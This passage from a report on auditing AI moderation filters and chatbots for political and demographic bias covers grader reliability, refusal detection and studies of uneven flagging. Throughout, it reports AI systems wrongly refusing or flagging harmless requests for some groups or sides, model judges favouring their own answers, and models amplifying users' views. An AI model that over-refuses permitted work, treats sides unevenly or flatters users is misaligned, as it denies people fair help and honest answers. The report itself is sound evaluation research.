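where Var(*x*) is the variation between questions and σ² is the average randomness in the model's answers to a single question. Repetition reduces only the randomness. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. Going further requires new questions.

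Repeating prompts is still worthwhile for borderline requests, but the auditor should average the runs into one score per prompt. Repeated refusals are also correlated. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that after Llama 3.1 8B refused a prompt about a tweet, it was more likely to refuse when asked again.

Some auditors set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, but Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting. At temperature 0, the model may always refuse a prompt that it would otherwise refuse 60% of the time, which exaggerates the differences between prompts. In another of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions.

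Rewordings of one request, like repeats, are not fully independent evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating uncertainty. Abboud and colleagues do the same with their scenarios. When Miller adjusted for related questions in a reading-comprehension test, the standard error tripled. Anthropic's nine pairs on each topic may also be related, so its 1,350 pairs could provide far less evidence than 1,350 independent pairs would.

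### Moving a filter's threshold

A filter's flag rates depend on its threshold as well as its scores. In this invented example, a filter scores five insults to Democrats and five equally harsh insults to Republicans:

| Target | Scores | Flagged above 0.3 | Flagged above 0.5 | Flagged above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.42, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.90 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Republicans | 0.38, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.88 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

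The insults to Democrats score only 0.06 higher on average. At a threshold of 0.5, this difference becomes a 60-point gap in flagging rates, because most scores are close to that value. At 0.3 or 0.7 the gap disappears, although the filter still gives insults to Democrats higher scores.

An auditor who tested only one threshold could therefore find a serious bias or none, depending on the threshold. Reporting results at several thresholds and comparing the scores themselves is more informative. Proebsting and colleagues compare median scores when a filter provides scores. In the example, the medians are 0.54 and 0.46 at every threshold. The flag rate at the threshold a company uses still matters, because users experience the flag rather than the score.

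### Detecting refusals

To calculate a refusal rate, researchers must first decide which responses are refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", but this can miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it found only 53 of the 94 refusals. Most of those it missed used indirect language.

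Phrase lists are more accurate in some settings than in others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals.

A list tailored to one model can do even better. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) used a list built after reading responses to 250 prompts. In a manual check of 504 responses, the list caught 98.5% of refusals and flagged no compliant responses. But the paper defined refusal unusually broadly, as any failure to complete a sentence as instructed, including a request for the full prompt. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals it counted were explicit, such as "I cannot", so an auditor counting only explicit refusals would have reported about 2% of that total.

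Phrase matching is especially risky in political audits if a model refuses the two sides in different styles. Suppose it declines 20 of 100 requests from each side. It answers "I cannot" to 18 of the left-leaning requests but only 8 of the right-leaning ones, and answers the other 12 with a vague paragraph about the complexity of the issue. Phrase matching would show a gap of 10 points against the left, even though the model refused both sides equally often.

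Model graders can recognise indirect refusals because they assess the whole response. Martorell and colleagues instructed their grader to count a response as a refusal if it contained no significant content that advanced the user's goal, so help that followed a warning or an initial "no" still counted as help. The grader's labels matched the majority human label on 88% of 60 responses. The human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other, so some of the remaining 12% may be ambiguous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises testing a grader on the specific task before relying on it, since graders can favour longer responses or particular keywords.

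### How reliable are model graders?

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader for its political test. To judge even-handedness, the grader compares both responses in a pair and picks one of three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The grader also rates each response for refusal on a scale from literal compliance to unhelpful non-compliance.

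Anthropic's documentation for the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, states that the test averages refusal results across the two responses in each pair, so the published refusal rate would be the same even if every refusal fell on one side. The even-handedness score should detect many of those cases, but it doesn't show which side was treated worse. To find the difference in refusal rates between the sides, a reader has to check the individual responses.

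Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 judge a sample covering 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

These percentages somewhat overstate the graders' reliability, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders who passed nearly everything would usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With 92% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.55 implies that the graders would have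 agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Anthropic cautions that the high share of even-handed pairs makes the absolute figures hard to interpret, and considers the comparison with humans more useful.

The disagreements matter more than their number suggests because some of them involve the kind of evasion that an audit of selective refusal is meant to catch. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request, for instance by saying only that the issue was complex and that people held different views. GPT-5 also passed some pairs with clear imbalances in evidence or persuasiveness. Claude graded these pairs as not even-handed. A study that used GPT-5 with the same instructions could therefore underestimate selective refusal.

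Thresholds affect graders as well as filters. When Anthropic compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders, it could read Claude's probability for each verdict but not GPT-5's. It lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to compare how often the two graders found that a response acknowledged opposing views. It left the threshold at 0.5 for even-handedness and refusals.

### Should a company's model grade its own bias?

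Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that "AI companies shouldn’t grade themselves on ideological bias", and criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for using their own models as judges. A model with a political slant may not detect it, just as partisans rarely consider themselves biased. Hall also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Even if the ratings were accurate, he argues, the public would have little reason to trust a company's assessment of its own product.

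Hall and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked people instead. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised responses from 24 models on 30 political topics. This avoids self-grading, but it measures whether people perceive an answer as slanted, and the team acknowledges in *Measuring Perceived Slant* that users may see a slant in accurate information. The study also asked about the answers models gave, so it cannot replace a count of refusals.

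Anthropic's checks with other graders partly address Hall's concern. There is no obvious reason to expect GPT-5, a competitor's model, to favour Claude, yet its even-handedness scores for the tested models correlated at 0.86 with the scores Claude gave. The comparison covered only six models, so one unusual model could change this figure a lot. Still, the result makes it less likely that Claude's scores came from simple favouritism.

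Evidence that model judges favour their own answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight model judges ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections of story constraints, a task with no writing style to recognise. The judges showed no preference for their own selections when they weren't told which model had made each one, but they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own, whoever had produced it. Favouritism also seems a smaller problem for Anthropic's even-handedness measure than for comparisons between different models, because both responses in a pair come from the same model.

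A political slant that all the graders share would be harder to detect. If Claude and GPT-5 both rated a weak argument for one side as adequate, they would agree and both be wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim show in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that model judges share many of their errors. They tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

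The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges with the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Three judges are therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. The tests were not political, so the correlation could be higher or lower for political bias. Still, agreement between Claude and GPT-5 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

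Model judges are more consistent than human raters, but that doesn't prove their ratings are more accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that ratings of a response's wordiness had a correlation with its length of 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for humans. Adding more model judges would have made the ratings look more reliable without correcting their shared reliance on length.

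Abboud and colleagues used stricter checks. Their main grader was Claude Opus 4.5, and they tested no Anthropic models. They presented each pair in both orders, had a second model regrade everything, and asked two people to grade 50 pairs without seeing the scores the grading models gave. The second model gave bias scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the 15-point scale but ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so comparisons between models may be more trustworthy than any single score.

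They also hid the countries' names from the graders, which barely changed Claude's scores. This is good evidence that the graders were not simply favouring particular countries. The same check is much harder for opposing viewpoints, because a grader can tell which side an essay against abortion takes even with every name removed. For viewpoints, auditors need people from both political sides to grade a sample of the same responses, to check whether the grading model's verdicts match one side's more closely than the other's.

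## Do moderation filters flag attacks on some groups and parties more readily?

Filters are simpler to audit than chatbots, because they return a score for any text and the auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as a refusal. Several audits have found that filters score the same insult differently depending on its target. Most of this evidence concerns demographic groups, such as religions and nationalities, and much less concerns political parties.

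### Rozado's audit of OpenAI's filter

David Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* (2023) reported an early audit for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado combined 19 sentence templates with 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour to make 6,764 derogatory sentences. He inserted the name of each of 78 groups into every one, producing more than half a million sentences, and ran them through OpenAI's moderation filter as it worked in January 2023. He examined only the filter's hate category.

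The filter gave its highest average scores to insults aimed at disabled people, Black people and gay people, and its lowest to insults aimed at the wealthy. Women ranked 21st and men 51st. Muslims (10th), Jews (14th) and Hindus (18th) ranked above Christians (37th) and atheists (55th), and Asians (5th) ranked above white people (25th). All 12 political labels were in the lower half of the ranking. In every matched pair, though, the filter scored insults to the left-leaning group higher:

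| Left-leaning target | Rank out of 78 | Right-leaning target | Rank out of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 47 | Right-wingers | 69 |
| Left-wing people | 49 | Right-wing people | 59 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Leftists | 61 | Rightists | 70 |
| Democrat voters | 67 | Republican voters | 76 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

The brief presents these results as bar charts, without a percentage for each group. The chart titles describe the likelihood that the filter flags a sentence, but the axis labels refer to average hate scores. These measures can differ a good deal, so the ranking of groups is more reliable than any rate read off a bar.

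Rozado reports how much of the variation in scores each comparison explains: 7.8% for women and men, 6.6% for the eight ideological labels and 2.4% for the four party labels. By this measure, party mattered about a third as much as sex. Percentages this small are compatible with wide gaps, because the sentences also vary a great deal in harshness. For example, if a filter flagged 64% of the insults to women and 36% of the same insults to men, the target's sex would explain only 7.8% of the variation in flags.

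Rozado concluded that the filter was often, but not always, more protective of groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. He acknowledged that this didn't explain the party result, since few people see Democrats as a disadvantaged group. The filter also didn't particularly protect elderly, poor or less educated people. OpenAI's definition of hate leaves out political affiliation, which could explain why both parties ranked so low but not why Republicans ranked below Democrats.

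The choice of name also affected the scores. "Blacks" ranked 2nd and "African Americans" 19th, a bigger gap in rank than between Democrats and Republicans. Some of the difference between any two groups may therefore come from the names used for them. But wording alone would probably not favour the left in all six pairs, and Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

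A more serious limitation is that nobody labelled the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. The audit shows that the filter treated the groups unequally, but not whether it was too strict about insults to Democrats or too lenient about insults to Republicans.

### Identical attacks, seven systems

OpenAI has updated its filter since then, so the 2023 ranking may no longer describe it. The closest thing to a retest is *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), which used seven systems, including a later version of OpenAI's filter, to score attacks on 125 groups, among them Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives. It neither confirms nor refutes Rozado's party result, because it used different templates and doesn't discuss how the two parties' scores compared.

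Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful claim, for example that its members are "a plague on society". Most sentences also incited hostility, ranging from a vague call for action to a demand for extermination. The researchers used the same 7,668 sentences for every group. Besides OpenAI's filter, they tested a filter from the French company Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models instructed to rate hate speech: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

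The average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's filter. This comparison is less straightforward than it looks, because the two companies' dedicated filters return their confidence that a text is hateful, while the general models rated its severity from 1 to 10. Comparing two groups within one system avoids the problem. The paper gives figures for two groups that are useful here, "woke people" and Christians:

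| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's filter | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

All six systems scored attacks on Christians higher, and OpenAI's filter showed by far the largest gap. This is some evidence against the view that filters always favour the left, but it isn't a clean test of left against right because it compares a religion with a political attitude, and OpenAI's definition of hate covers only the religion. The gap was less than a third as large for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no definition to follow in this test.

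Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation had the highest average score (0.822), followed by race (0.786), gender (0.769) and religion (0.737). Ideology averaged 0.557. As in Rozado's ranking, demographic targets scored higher than political ones. But the averages exaggerate some of the contrast, because five of the eight names in the sexual orientation category appear to be slurs, which would raise any sentence's score, and the ideology category combines mainstream parties with Nazis and fascists.

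Fasching and Lelkes also estimated, for each group, the score at which each system was equally likely to flag a sentence or pass it. OpenAI's filter appeared to use a cut-off of about 0.40 for every group, and Mistral's filter 0.629. The general models were less consistent. Mistral Large's cut-off was around 0.4 for both Christians and "woke people" but around 0.5 for Asians, so it would tend to flag an attack on Christians that it rated 0.45 and pass an attack on Asians with the same rating. A fixed cut-off prevents this, but a system can still score similar attacks differently depending on the group.

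Vague instructions don't seem to explain the disagreements. The researchers tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, varying the detail of the instructions and the definitions of hate speech. Each general model gave nearly the same verdicts with every prompt, but different models still disagreed substantially. This is some evidence that a more precise rule wouldn't make filters agree, at least on sentences as blatant as these. The experiment measured consistency rather than evenness between parties, as did the experiments on wording described earlier.

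The study compares the systems with one another, not with human judgement, so it can't show which of them is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the results with people's perceptions of hate speech.

### Political text that attacks nobody

Filters can also treat parties unequally by flagging harmless text. Fasching and Lelkes ran positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people", through the same systems. Most systems scored them near zero, but Mistral's filter gave praise for Republicans an average score above 0.1, and Perspective API's result was similar. Both also gave raised scores to praise for blind people and white-collar workers, so this is not evidence of bias against one party in particular. The paper gives no matching figure for Democrats.

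Mistral's filter scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Mistral's filter seems to treat a notorious group's name as strong evidence of hate, while OpenAI's seems to rely more on what the sentence says about the group. Either approach is defensible for the Klan, but the first risks penalising people for merely mentioning ordinary parties.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, compared the two parties directly. They took 5,000 comments from news sites that human raters had judged harmless and added a short introduction to each, in the form "In a discussion about [something], [someone] commented". They changed only the bracketed words, which referred to Democrats, Republicans, politics in general, the workplace or nothing in particular. Three general models then rated the comments for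 toxicity.

Compared with the neutral introduction, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged an extra 1.16% of the comments with the Republican introduction and an extra 0.38% with the Democratic one. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 1.06% and 0.18%. For GPT-4 Turbo they were 0.16% and zero, a difference of about eight comments in 5,000, which could be chance. The models are now old and the effects are small, but all three wrongly flagged more comments with the Republican introduction than with the Democratic one.

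It's less clear which party this harms. The extra flags would penalise Republican speech if the model took the comment as coming from a Republican, but would protect Republicans if it took the comment as an attack on them. A sentence such as "Yes you are", which GPT-3.5 Turbo rated as toxic on its own, could be read either way.

Safety warnings unrelated to hate can also differ by party. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe but gave no such warning for ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The incident involved only one pair of websites, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats the parties in general.

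### Requests to abuse demographic groups

Chatbots can also treat groups unevenly when users ask them to write abuse. Khorramrouz and Levy tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B with 32,800 requests each, using malicious templates that covered nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. They did not include parties or ideologies, so their results apply only to demographic targets.

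Among the ten religions, all the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Christians and atheists were repeatedly among the three least protected groups. Every model wrote abuse about heterosexual people more readily than about people of any other sexual orientation. Gemini and Llama protected transgender men and women the most, but GPT-4o's differences between genders were small enough to be chance (p = 0.087).

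These results resemble Rozado's ranking for religion and sexual orientation but differ for women and men, who were the two least protected of the five gender groups. A difference in a company's filter therefore doesn't necessarily appear in chatbots.

The researchers tested Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with it set to block only the content it rated most likely to be harmful. Ethiopians, Turks and Indians were among the most protected nationalities both times. Since the pattern appeared even with the filter off, it probably came at least partly from the model's training.

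Khorramrouz and Levy also combined identities, using half of the templates and 24 combinations. When they paired a strongly protected group with a weakly protected one, the models usually refused about as often as for the strongly protected group alone. For example, adding a transgender identity to a nationality often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for the nationality alone. We would expect this pattern if a single mention of certain groups is enough to make a model more likely to refuse.

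The refusal counts seem fairly reliable. The researchers used common phrases to identify about 72% of the responses as refusals, then had each model classify its remaining responses. On a sample of 500, the labels closely matched those of two human annotators, scoring about 92% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

### Acceptable text that filters flag

The studies of insults measure how well a filter protects each group, while Proebsting and colleagues measured how often a filter wrongly flags acceptable text about a group. They tested five systems: Perspective API, Google Cloud's moderation service, OpenAI's filter, Meta's Llama Guard and a Claude model with Anthropic's moderation prompt. The test material was about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes.

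Overall, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 20% of acceptable short texts, and Claude about 60%. For longer texts, the rates were 3% and 8%. OpenAI's filter flagged acceptable short texts about non-Christian religions 2.19 times as often as acceptable short texts in general.

Wrongful flagging affected men as well as minorities. Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable longer texts about men, roughly three times its overall rate. Many of the wrongly flagged film and television summaries described shootings or other violence, so the cause may be the kind of stories the researchers classified as being about men.

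To separate some of these influences, Proebsting and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimated the effect of each identity while holding constant the other identities, the length of the text, and whether it came from the short or long collection. Exponentiating their published coefficients gives the factor by which each identity multiplies the odds of a wrongful flag. For OpenAI's filter, this factor was about 3.1 for non-Christian religions and 1.25 for Christianity. If an otherwise similar text had a 20% chance of a wrongful flag, a reference to a non-Christian religion would raise it to 43%. The factor for non-Christian religions was higher for Claude (3.8) and Llama Guard (5.4).

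The filters appeared to flag text about different groups for different reasons. They were more likely to wrongly flag text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about disability as self-harm. They wrongly flagged text about both gay and straight people as sexual.

Some of the results for Google's service are less worrying than they look. The service scores texts for subjects such as health, religion and politics as well as for harms, and the researchers used each text's highest score in any category. A summary of a film about a disabled person may therefore score highly only because the service correctly classified it as being about health.

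The audit classifies texts by whom they are about, not by who wrote them, so it only indirectly supports the complaint that filters suppress minorities' own speech. Earlier findings that toxicity filters wrongly flag African American English support it more directly. Another limit is that no statistical model can fully adjust for the differences between real texts about two groups.

The researchers did not compare parties, but politics came up often when they read samples of the filters' errors. Of 50 short texts that OpenAI's filter had wrongly flagged, 42 mentioned political figures, systems or ideologies. The count was 35 for Claude and 6 for Perspective API. The researchers didn't report which side the flagged texts took, or how common politics was among the texts that the filters correctly passed. Still, the large difference between systems suggests that some are much more sensitive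 to political argument than others.

### How one filter can do both

Some critics complain that moderation filters protect minorities more than everyone else, while others complain that the filters silence minorities. The same filter can do both if it reacts to a group's name.

Suppose a filter flags any text that scores above 0.5 and has learned to add 0.2 to the score of any text that mentions Muslims. It would flag a mild insult about Muslims, which scores 0.6, but not the same insult about Lutherans, which scores 0.4. Muslims would therefore get more protection from insults. But the filter would also flag a Muslim's complaint about strangers calling him a terrorist, because the added 0.2 raises its score from 0.35 to 0.55. This side effect occurs whether or not the extra protection is justified.

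OpenAI's filter shows signs of both effects. The table combines Rozado's rankings for insults with Proebsting and colleagues' results for acceptable text. In the last column, a figure above 1 means the identity raised the odds of a wrongful flag.

| Groups | Rank for insults, January 2023 | Effect on the odds of a wrongful flag, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims / Christians | 10 / 37 | 3.1 (all non-Christian religions) / 1.25 |
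| Gay people / straight people | 3 / 27 | 1.7 (all LGBT people) / 1.0 |
| Women / men | 21 / 51 | 2.0 / 1.6 |
| Black people / white people | 2 / 25 | 1.4 (all non-white people) / 1.6 |
| Disabled people / non-disabled people | 1 / 23 | 0.9 / not measured |

For religion, sexual orientation and gender, the group with more protection from insults also had more of its acceptable text wrongly flagged. Race and disability did not follow this pattern. The filter ranked insults to Black people far above insults to white people, but references to white people raised the odds of a wrongful flag slightly more than references to non-white people did. Disabled people had the most protection from insults in Rozado's ranking, yet acceptable text about disability had slightly lower odds of a wrongful flag than other text. Because the two audits used different versions of the filter and somewhat different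 groups, they can't prove that one version had both faults. They suggest that the two faults can occur separately but often occur together.

The evidence on political parties is too thin for a similar table. Rozado tested how OpenAI's filter treats insults to the two parties, while Wang and colleagues tested how three general models treat harmless comments. Nobody appears to have run both tests on the same filter. If both results held for a single filter, Republicans would get less protection from insults and also see more harmless discussion flagged, which is worse than the trade-off that many minorities seem to face.

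A filter that is stricter about everything catches more hateful texts but also wrongly flags more acceptable ones. Civelli and colleagues found this when they gave Llama 3.1 70B different political personas and had it classify 10,000 texts about demographic groups. With right-wing authoritarian personas, it caught 73.8% of the hateful texts on average. With left-wing libertarian personas, it caught 83.5% but wrongly flagged about 1,850 acceptable texts, up from about 1,540. If a filter is stricter only when a text mentions a particular group, both effects are limited to texts about that group.

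Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, raising it to 0.7 would let through the Muslim's complaint, but also the insult and a severe insult to Lutherans that scored 0.65. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial filters, found that they flagged too much for some groups and too little for others. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation*, one of the researchers recommends that companies test for both kinds of error and recalibrate their filters with the help of marginalised communities.

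Training can separate the two effects to some extent. One dataset that Proebsting and colleagues used consists of short phrases such as "hug gay", with different identities substituted into the same phrase. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar templates, and the filter wrongly flagged almost none of the acceptable phrases about men, women, Christians, disabled people or any racial group. But it wrongly flagged phrases about straight people at 1.8 times its overall rate, and phrases about LGBT people at 3.6 times. The disparities were more widespread on real comments, where the name of a group comes with an argument about it.

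## Do chatbots refuse or redirect one side's requests more often?

In a 2024 test, three models refused more often to write in a right-wing voice than in a left-wing one. Newer models turn down few political requests, but their developers publish only an overall refusal rate, not separate rates for each side, so it is unclear whether a gap remains. Recent audits find that models treat the two sides more unevenly in what they write than in what they refuse, though most don't show which side fares worse.

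### Early tests

One way to extend the comparison of the Biden and Trump poems is to request poems about many politicians and count the refusals by party. Reuter and Schulze (2023) came close to doing this in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They had ChatGPT list the 100 most notable political figures in the United States, along with their parties. They then put the names into eight templates, mostly requests for poems, which ranged from praise to open hostility. They labelled the responses to the resulting 700 prompts by hand.

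Reuter and Schulze's paper doesn't give a refusal rate for either party, because they wanted to predict refusals from the wording of a prompt. In a different dataset, made up of 10,000 questions from Quora, they found that "trump" was one of the words that best predicted a refusal. Many of those questions were meant to provoke, and words such as "men", "muslims" and "stupid" also predicted refusals. Reuter and Schulze point out that ChatGPT may have been reluctant to discuss Trump, or people may have asked more objectionable questions about him. They released their data, so someone could calculate the rates by party.

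The researchers counted 646 of 1,706 hand-labelled responses as refusals, but only 346 of these were outright rejections. Another 215 were redirections, in which ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question. Most of the rest disputed something the prompt had assumed.

Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared refusals by political side in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The team, mostly from the Alan Turing Institute in London, built a test called DisElect with 2,200 requests for material that could serve a disinformation campaign in a British election, plus 50 harmless election questions. Some requests concern voting procedures and others members of Parliament (MPs). Most specify a left-wing or right-wing persona, meaning the author whose voice the model should imitate rather than the user.

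Most of the 13 models refused almost nothing, though the oldest produced poor text. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of any group of requests. All three refused the right-wing persona more often than the left-wing one, both in requests about voting procedures and in those about MPs. They also refused more often when the targeted MP was Labour rather than Conservative, or a woman rather than a man. The requests paired every MP with both personas, so the gap between personas can't come from their targeting different politicians.

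A second experiment used the same MP and the same accusation with each persona. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of the right-wing requests but apparently none of the left-wing ones. This strengthens the evidence that the persona affects refusals, although "right-wing" may suggest extremism more strongly than "left-wing" does. The researchers didn't try milder labels, such as "Conservative voter".

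A model should refuse most requests for election disinformation, so the main fault in these results was that the three models helped the left-wing persona too readily. The results don't show that the models denied conservatives help with legitimate work. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material would look harmless out of context, so some of the refusals are debatable. They also labelled some responses as "soft refusals", meaning the model gave a neutral or opposing text instead of the one requested, but they didn't break these down by persona.

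All three models are now old. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, already refused far fewer of the requests than Llama 2 did.

### Anthropic's paired requests

In late 2025, Anthropic ran a larger test on six much newer models, using 1,350 pairs of opposing requests across nine types of task. It judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of the pairs even-handedly, followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic regards the differences between the top four as too small to matter.

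The refusal rate was near zero for Grok 4, 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4, the highest of the six models. Test conditions differed, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The main grader was also a Claude model, though a GPT-5 grader gave broadly similar results.

Anthropic doesn't report refusals by side, but the gap between the two sides' refusal rates can't be more than twice the overall rate, because each pair contains one request from each side and the overall rate is therefore the average of the two. Llama 4's overall rate of 9% could mean that it refused 9% of the requests from each side, or none from one side and 18% from the other. The gap could be at most 6 points for Sonnet 4.5 and must have been close to zero for Grok 4.

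The same arithmetic shows that refusals can't explain all of the unevenness. At most 18% of Llama 4's pairs contained a refusal, and that is if each refusal fell in a different pair. But 34% of its pairs failed the even-handedness test, so in at least 16% of them Llama 4 treated the two sides unevenly without refusing either request.

Phan and colleagues used Anthropic's pairs to test several newer models in 2026. The last two columns of this table apply the same calculation to their results:

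| Model | Pairs treated evenly | Overall refusal rate | Largest possible refusal gap | Pairs uneven without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 16 points | 0% or more |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 2 points | at least 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 6 points | at least 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 14 points | at least 4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 20 points | at least 27% |

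GPT-5.5 refused almost no requests but still treated a tenth of the pairs unevenly, so the unevenness must be mostly in the quality of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar even-handedness score, but all of its uneven pairs could have involved a refusal. A single even-handedness score therefore doesn't show whether a model refuses one side's requests more often or gives that side worse answers.

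Grok 4.3 treated only 53% of the pairs evenly, compared with 96% for Grok 4 in Anthropic's test. Some of this drop may be real, since Grok 4.3 also did badly on a separate set of paired prompts that Phan and colleagues wrote. But they used GPT-5.5 as their grader, while Anthropic used Claude, and the two tests may also have used different system prompts. Scores can vary even for the same model, as with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic scored at 95%, five points above the figure in the table.

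### Newer Claude models

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document describing its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards include results from the same 1,350 pairs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two different sets of safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 treated 98.3% of the pairs evenly and refused 2.1% of the requests, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Both Mythos models ran without a system prompt.

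The largest possible refusal gap fell from about 10 points to about 4. Anthropic attributes the better even-handedness score to two kinds of task: humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Essays and factual analysis apparently improved the score little, so a test limited to them could have missed the change.

The discussion in the card gives no refusal rates by side, and neither does the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June 2026 that refused 4.7% of the requests. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 5 card that the model rarely declined "regardless of the perspective requested". This implies that neither side had a high refusal rate, but the two rates could still differ by up to 9 points. Anthropic has released the prompts and the grader's instructions, so outsiders could run the test and count the refusals on each side.

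### OpenAI's charged questions

OpenAI tested its own models in October 2025 with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

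Refusals were rare. When the models showed bias, they usually expressed opinions, covered one side selectively or amplified the user's view. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than any others, including charged conservative ones.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the liberal questions pushed the responses left or right. Since the models often amplified users' views and seldom dismissed them, they probably agreed too readily with angry liberals. If so, they favoured the left in a way that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals. But the charged liberal and conservative questions aren't closely matched. One published example asks why conservatives "weaponize 'family values'" to take away women's rights, and its conservative counterpart asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. Differences in subject and tone might explain part of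 the result.

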